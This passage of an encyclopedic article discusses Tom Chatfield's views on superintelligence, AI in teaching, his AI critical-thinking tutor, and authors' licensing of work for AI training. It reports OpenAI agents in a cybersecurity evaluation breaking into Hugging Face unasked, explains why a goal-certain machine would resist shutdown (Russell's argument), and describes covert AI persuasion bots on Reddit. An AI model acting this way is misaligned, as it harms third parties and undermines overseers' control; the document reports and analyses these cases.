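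He also explains well why people stop noticing such choices. In an extract from the introduction, which The AG published as *We need a conception of the human-made world that acknowledges its continuities*, he quotes the novelist Douglas Adams, who borrowed a definition of technology as "stuff that doesn't work yet". People no longer think of chairs as technology because chairs work. Adams thought people would stop thinking of computers as technology too, and that everyone should stop worrying. Chatfield replied that people most need to question the technology they have stopped noticing, and that to love something is "to be obliged to worry" about its history and purposes.

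Jon Turney reviewed *Wise Animals* for theartsdesk, calling it excellent and giving it four stars. He thought Chatfield too scrupulous to offer one big idea that explains all of history. He complained that the book is slightly negative because each chapter argues against a "delusion", and that it has little on energy, weapons or the life sciences. He also objected that Chatfield assumes people mean well and says little about those who want technology in order to dominate others. Chatfield writes that humanity is on "an exponential path to something unprecedented", which Turney thought sounded like the faith in perpetual progress that the book attacks.

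Turney's most serious objection was that Chatfield calls for better ways of developing technology without explaining how anyone could bring them about. Almost the only example Chatfield gave was the Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign that grew out of Buolamwini's discovery, and he had already used it in 2021. Turney also regretted the lack of any discussion of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. Two months after publication, Chatfield discussed them with Flyn and praised a recent book that treats them as a sophisticated labour movement. He said that societies had only gradually worked out how to make industry compatible with human bodies and minds. This partly answers Turney's main objection, and the answer involves unions and laws more than virtues.

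### Superintelligence and the singularity

In the OneZero essay, Chatfield wrote that superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, may be "the most telling myth of our time". He disliked even the benign version, in which wise machines answer society's hardest questions, because he wanted people to keep the power to argue about what such machines are for and whom they serve. This objection applies whether or not superintelligence is possible.

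Chatfield gave his fullest account of the subject in 2025, on The Examined Life. The singularity is a supposed point after which AI improves itself so fast that no one can foresee the future. He compared it to the Last Judgement, because the machines are expected either to save humanity or to damn it. Believers who think that only the final judgement matters may stop caring about anything else, and he saw the same risk in people who judge everything by whether it leads to a good superintelligence. He preferred limited, debatable progress, such as reducing the number of children who die of disease, where people can say what they intend to do, what it will cost and why it is worth it.

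He accepted that the idea of the singularity "may have a lot of truth in it", and that AI might prove as transformative as its proponents expect. Even then, he thought the religious shape of the story would draw attention away from suffering and injustice that already exist. He made a similar complaint about effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, especially those who focus on the very long term. He called this "bad consequentialism", meaning that it relies too much on confident forecasts and so fails by its own test of results. He had told Flyn that some technologists reasoned backwards from an imagined future while insisting that they were being logical.

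Other writers have made similar arguments since. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) describes a techno-utopian dream of escaping the body and death.

The comparison with religion explains why the story appeals to people, but it cannot show whether the story is true. Warnings about nuclear war also involve a coming catastrophe and a call to repent, yet nuclear weapons are real. Chatfield seems to accept this, so his case depends on the claim that worrying about future AI takes people's attention from present harms, and he offers little evidence that it does. People who worry about the long term also don't need to be confident that disaster is coming. They can argue that even a small chance of a very large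 disaster deserves some effort, though the size of that chance is often a guess. In 2021 Chatfield had been warmer towards people with these worries, and found "much to admire (and heed)" in warnings about worst cases.

The five books he chose for Flyn also include "Human Compatible", by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the people who worry. Russell wants machines to remain uncertain about what goal is worth pursuing and to accept being switched off. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards, while one that is unsure can treat a human reaching for the switch as evidence that it is making a mistake. Chatfield praised the book for avoiding hype, and the notes to Joel's podcast *Tom Chatfield on how tech has made us what we are* also mention his call for doubt in the design of intelligent systems.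 This is a change from 2020, when he thought that attention to the inside of machines was a distraction from politics. Russell's proposal is about the inside of the machine, and it matters most if machines may become capable enough to resist their owners.

By 2026, people who feared this could point to things AI systems had done. In July, for example, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

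The break-in does not show that superintelligence is near or that a singularity will happen, and Chatfield's complaint about overconfidence still applies to anyone who claims it does. But someone who takes it as a warning is reasoning forwards from an event, which is what he asked for when he told Flyn that people should focus on real problems and test their theories. It was also a present harm of the kind that people concerned about advanced AI had feared, so paying attention to it meant taking both present harms and those fears seriously.

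His political questions still apply, because OpenAI built the agents and was responsible for containing them. His 2020 statement that "responsibilities and intentions equally lie outside the system itself" is harder to defend. Responsibility may well lie with the company, but OpenAI did not ask its agents to attack Hugging Face, and explaining why they did so requires studying the agents as well as their builders.

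Chatfield made all these remarks before the break-in, and it is unclear whether the break-in has changed his view. But he told The Examined Life in 2025 that he distrusted people who were very certain about AI, and that within a year he might change his mind about "half the things I've said".

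## AI in teaching and authorship

Chatfield's work on AI in education grew out of two textbooks he wrote for the academic publisher Sage, "Critical Thinking" (2017) and "How to Think" (2021). He states in his biography that he researched the first as a visiting associate at the Oxford Internet Institute. According to the institute, he held the post only from February to March 2017, so he probably did much of the research elsewhere.

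The textbooks cover deductive reasoning, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and inductive reasoning, in which they only make it likely, along with rhetoric, cognitive bias and the scientific method. These topics are not specific to computers, but they became more useful once students had chatbots, which can give a fluent answer to almost any question. The hard part now is telling a good answer from a bad one. Chatfield has since designed business courses for The Economist on critical thinking and on understanding AI, according to Social Science Space's *Tom Chatfield on What Skills We Need in an AI Age* (2026).

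### What an assignment is for

Chatfield's white paper *AI and the Future of Pedagogy*, which Sage published in November 2025, began with the purpose of schoolwork. Children write stories and undergraduates run experiments in order to learn, not because the world is short of stories or science needs their results. "The process is the purpose," he wrote. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay therefore misses the learning that the essay was assigned for.

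He supported this with research on memory and attention. Working memory is easily overwhelmed, so beginners learn more from worked examples than from struggling with a hard problem. Students also remember more when they spread practice over time, mix different kinds of problem and explain how new material fits with what they know. Chatfield wants teachers to remove difficulty that only overloads students and keep the difficulty that makes them think. Studies of tutoring software since the 1990s support this approach, because the best programs gave prompt feedback and hints but left students to find the answer. But most of this research predates large language models, and Chatfield called for long-term studies of how AI affects students' skills.

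In a December 2024 survey, 92 per cent of British undergraduates said they used AI tools. Many institutions have responded with supervised exams, handwritten work and software that tries to detect AI text. Chatfield accepted that some of this may be necessary for now, but he thought it was the wrong direction. He argued that detection software is unreliable and sometimes discriminates, that policing turns teachers and students into opponents, and that students still don't learn to use AI well. The reliability problem doesn't apply to supervised handwritten exams, which remain one of the few ways to find out what a student can do alone.

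Chatfield recommended that students use AI openly and account for how they used it. At the Wharton business school, Ethan Mollick's students submit a log of their prompts with their business plans and explain which of the AI's suggestions they kept, changed or rejected. The literature scholar Christopher Jimenez had students answer six autobiographical questions, then had GPT-3, an early large language model, guess their age, race, class and religion from the answers. The students wrote about the guesses and the biases behind them. Chatfield also wanted students to help write the marking criteria and to defend their work aloud. He proposed trial courses in which failed experiments with AI would not lower grades, and credit for students who master the material at their own pace.

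These examples show that such assignments are possible, but not that students learn more from them. A student can ask a chatbot to write the reflective log as well.

Wonkhe's *Educator expertise is needed to work out how AI can uplift*, an enthusiastic response by the higher education site's editor, gives a good reason for leaving the details to those who teach each subject. Universities may let AI do "administrative" parts of study, such as compiling a bibliography, but some of those tasks may be how students get to know the field. Someone who teaches the subject is more likely to know which ones than someone writing a general policy.

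Chatfield was less careful with an experiment from the University of Zurich. Researchers there secretly posted AI-written arguments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. Human contributors change someone's mind about 3 per cent of the time. The bots did so 17 per cent of the time, or 18 per cent when they used details from a person's profile. Chatfield called the deception extremely alarming, but he took up the neuroscientist David Eagleman's suggestion that the bots had simply argued better, and thought openly labelled bots could sharpen people's thinking. The figures measure how persuasive the bots were, not whether they were right. People may also be less guarded when they think they are talking to another person, so a labelled bot might persuade fewer of them.

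### The cognitive co-pilot

Chatfield has tried to put these ideas into practice with a "cognitive co-pilot", an AI tutor in critical thinking that he is developing with the technologist Timo Hannay, Sage and City St George's, University of London. Sage has an interest in the project because it publishes the textbooks, supported the white paper and owns Social Science Space, the site where Chatfield has explained the tutor.

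Chatfield started by rewriting his textbook as a "knowledge base", the material from which a language model teaches. As he explained in Social Science Space's *A Box Unlocked, Not A Box Ticked* (2025), he ended up with a lean text for human readers and a separate version for the model, full of notes on how it should behave, what it should avoid and what each part is meant to teach.

The model teaches by Socratic questioning. It explains a concept in a few sentences, gives an example and asks the student for another. If the answer is good, it asks the student to apply the idea, often to their own subject. If the answer is wrong or shallow, it explains the idea another way and asks again. A "mastery gate" in its instructions stops the student from moving on until an answer shows understanding. The system also keeps a history, so a student who struggled with deduction last week can expect more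 questions about it.

In a test in June 2025, Chatfield played a student and presented this argument to the co-pilot as valid: all language models sometimes hallucinate (make things up), you are a language model, so you always hallucinate. The co-pilot replied that the conclusion did not follow and wrote out a correct version ending in "sometimes". Chatfield then argued that all humans sometimes get things wrong and he was human, so he sometimes got things wrong. The co-pilot congratulated him. But his second argument has the same form as the correction he had just read, and a student could produce it by swapping a few words. A better test of mastery would use an example that looked quite different.

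Chatfield also claimed that this kind of tutoring "sidesteps the authentication problem", the difficulty of knowing whose work a teacher is marking. The problem remains, because a student can paste the co-pilot's questions into another chatbot and paste the answers back. The stored history is also awkward for him because he objected in 2021 to monitoring students with Fitbits. He could reply that the co-pilot, unlike a Fitbit, makes students think, but it still monitors them.

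So far the evidence for the co-pilot is mostly about whether people like it. At a workshop in November 2024, twelve students and two tutors rated the co-pilot's effectiveness at 7.6 out of 10 on average. Eleven staff at another workshop in May 2025 saw promise in a tutor that adapts to each student, but had concerns about accuracy, over-reliance and the level of challenge. Chatfield and Hannay ran both workshops themselves and reported no measure of learning. In June 2026, Social Science Space described the co-pilot as still in development and gave no trial results. A useful trial would compare it with the printed textbook and an ordinary chatbot, then test the students some weeks later without any of the three.

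### Information and knowledge

Chatfield told Social Science Space in December 2025 that a language model has taken in far more books than any person but lacks common sense, empathy and a sense of social context. "It has information, but it doesn't have knowledge," he said. He based this on writing for the co-pilot, when he had to be extremely specific about his intentions before the model behaved consistently.

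Taken at face value, the claim proved false in 2026, when AI systems solved problems in mathematics that had long been open. Nobody could have looked up the solutions, because they did not exist yet. To find such a proof, a system has to choose methods that might work, combine them and notice when an argument fails. People would call that knowledge in a mathematician. Even a critic of the industry can accept how much has changed. Ball (2026) complained of a "fever dream of techno-utopianism" in the development of AI, in a piece titled *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*.

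Chatfield could answer that he meant tacit knowledge, which people pick up by living among others and cannot easily write down. Mathematics is unusually explicit, so a proof is poor evidence either way. This narrower claim is more plausible, but it needs its own support, and his trouble instructing a model in 2025 is weak evidence about later models. He was still interested in the difference between people and machines in October 2026, when he asked in New Philosopher's *Memory machines* whether machines that have memory can remember.

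In June 2026 he listed questions that he thought no AI could answer, however powerful, including what people love, why they get up in the morning and what they did yesterday. The last is a weak example, since many people's phones could answer it. The others are better examples, because people partly decide what they value by thinking about it, and even an accurate prediction does not make that decision for them.

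In *How should we be talking about AI?*, an earlier speech to an international congress of copyright licensing bodies, Chatfield (2023) called it dangerous to defend human work by naming things that only humans can produce. He expected AI to simulate virtually any output eventually. Even if a model could predict every Premier League result, he said, it would be absurd to call football "solved" and stop playing, because people care about the games.

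Chatfield's view of education depends on this argument, not on the claim about knowledge, so it would hold even if an algorithm knew everything. He told Social Science Space in 2026 that students who hand their thinking to an algorithm are not really learning, "even if it's excellent".

What AI models can do affects what is worth learning. Chatfield wants students to know enough to check a model's answers, but as models improve, checking becomes harder and finds fewer mistakes. He would then have to rely more on another of his reasons for study, what he calls "cognitive sovereignty", the ability to examine one's own thoughts, change one's mind and decide one's purposes.

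### Consent and payment for authors

Chatfield also defended human work on behalf of writers. He became chair of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) in August 2023 after six years on its board, during which he led the creation of its principles on AI, according to ALCS (2023). His term ended in January 2025, and ALCS (2025) named the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones as his successor that March.

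He also co-chaired the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which sells licences and distributes the money through ALCS and three other bodies. CLA announced that he would represent creators, and the poet Kit Fan has since taken over that post. Chatfield's biography lists him as a current member of the British Library Advisory Council.

In the 2023 speech, he accused technology companies of calling things inevitable when they are merely convenient, and impossible when they are inconvenient. His examples of the supposedly impossible were listing all of a model's training data and showing how the model reaches its outputs. He said that creators had a right to "recognition, consent and remuneration".

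In the speech, Chatfield mistakenly cited a model's "attention" mechanism to rebut the common claim that a single author's work is too small a part of the training data to matter. He said that attention treats some information as far more important than the rest. But attention calculates how much each word in the passage a model is processing should influence the treatment of the others. It does not rank the books in the training data. His simpler point, that developers need accurate, well-written text and get worse models from bad text, still holds because it does not depend on how attention works.

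ALCS surveyed 13,574 of its members and their estates in the summer of 2024. *A Brave New World?*, its report on the results, shows that 77 per cent did not know whether anyone had trained AI on their work. Of the 1,046 who believed someone had, only 7 per cent said that they or their publisher had given permission. In his published response, Chatfield emphasised that 81 per cent would take part in a licensing scheme. He wrote that writers "aren't against technological progress" but oppose exploitation.

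Chatfield made the society's members sound more willing to license their work for AI training than they were. The 81 per cent said they would want to take part if the society secured compensation. When the society asked about a licence for training AI, only 48 per cent supported it, 17 per cent did not and the rest were unsure. Chatfield also wrote that 96 per cent wanted payment for past use, but the correct figure was 92 per cent. Only about one member in nine replied, and they may have cared more about the issue than those who didn't.

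The main legal dispute was about opt-out systems, which let developers copy published works for training unless the owner objects. ALCS's *UK AI Regulation*, a position paper that quotes Chatfield as chair, opposed this approach because writers would have to watch for uses they cannot control, and because the technical signals for refusing are attached to a web address or a file, which often becomes separated from the text. ALCS wanted payment for past use, licences for future use and a legal duty on developers to disclose the works they use.

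AI developers have mostly answered that exceptions to copyright help innovation. An industry witness told the UK Parliament that start-ups can choose where to build, and that the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel are more permissive. According to News Sniffer's *Collective licence to ensure UK authors get paid*, Meta argued in its court defence that licensing so many books was not economically feasible because it would have to negotiate with millions of authors.

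A collective licence is a good answer to Meta's argument, because a developer can sign one agreement with a body representing many thousands of writers. ALCS, CLA and a publishers' body have since set up such a scheme, and CLA says it covers training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and systems that look up texts when they answer. It may not pay writers much. In 2025 ALCS could not say what they would earn, and each £1 million would come to £8 a head if split equally among its roughly 125,000 members, before any share for publishers. The scheme also does not stop developers from training models abroad.

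Some writers reject the principle behind the licence. One survey respondent thought that anyone, or anything, should be free to read an author's works and learn from them. Chatfield responds that writing matters for the human connections it creates. That gives readers a reason to want books by people, but it doesn't show that developers owe authors anything. That obligation has to come from copying authors' work without permission or from competing with them.

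Chatfield acknowledged in the white paper that he had tried Gemini, Claude and GPT-5 as "thinking partners". He called such systems astonishing tools but no substitute for reflection or for other people. His co-pilot teaches from a book whose author and publisher both agreed to the use. But it relies on a general language model, and most writers cannot find out whether their books were used to train one.

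In March 2026 the British government dropped its preference for an exception with an opt-out. Most respondents to its consultation had rejected the idea, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and ministers said they would not change the law until they were confident that a reform would work. Copying protected works for commercial AI training in Britain therefore still requires a licence, as Simmons & Simmons explains in *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026). This was a partial success for the position Chatfield had supported, though he had left the chair fourteen months earlier and many others had campaigned for it. Developers still had no new duty to disclose what they train on. The committee chair, Caroline Dinenage, wrote in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter of 13 October, that the government had yet to set out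 what regulatory action it would take, and asked which minister was now responsible.
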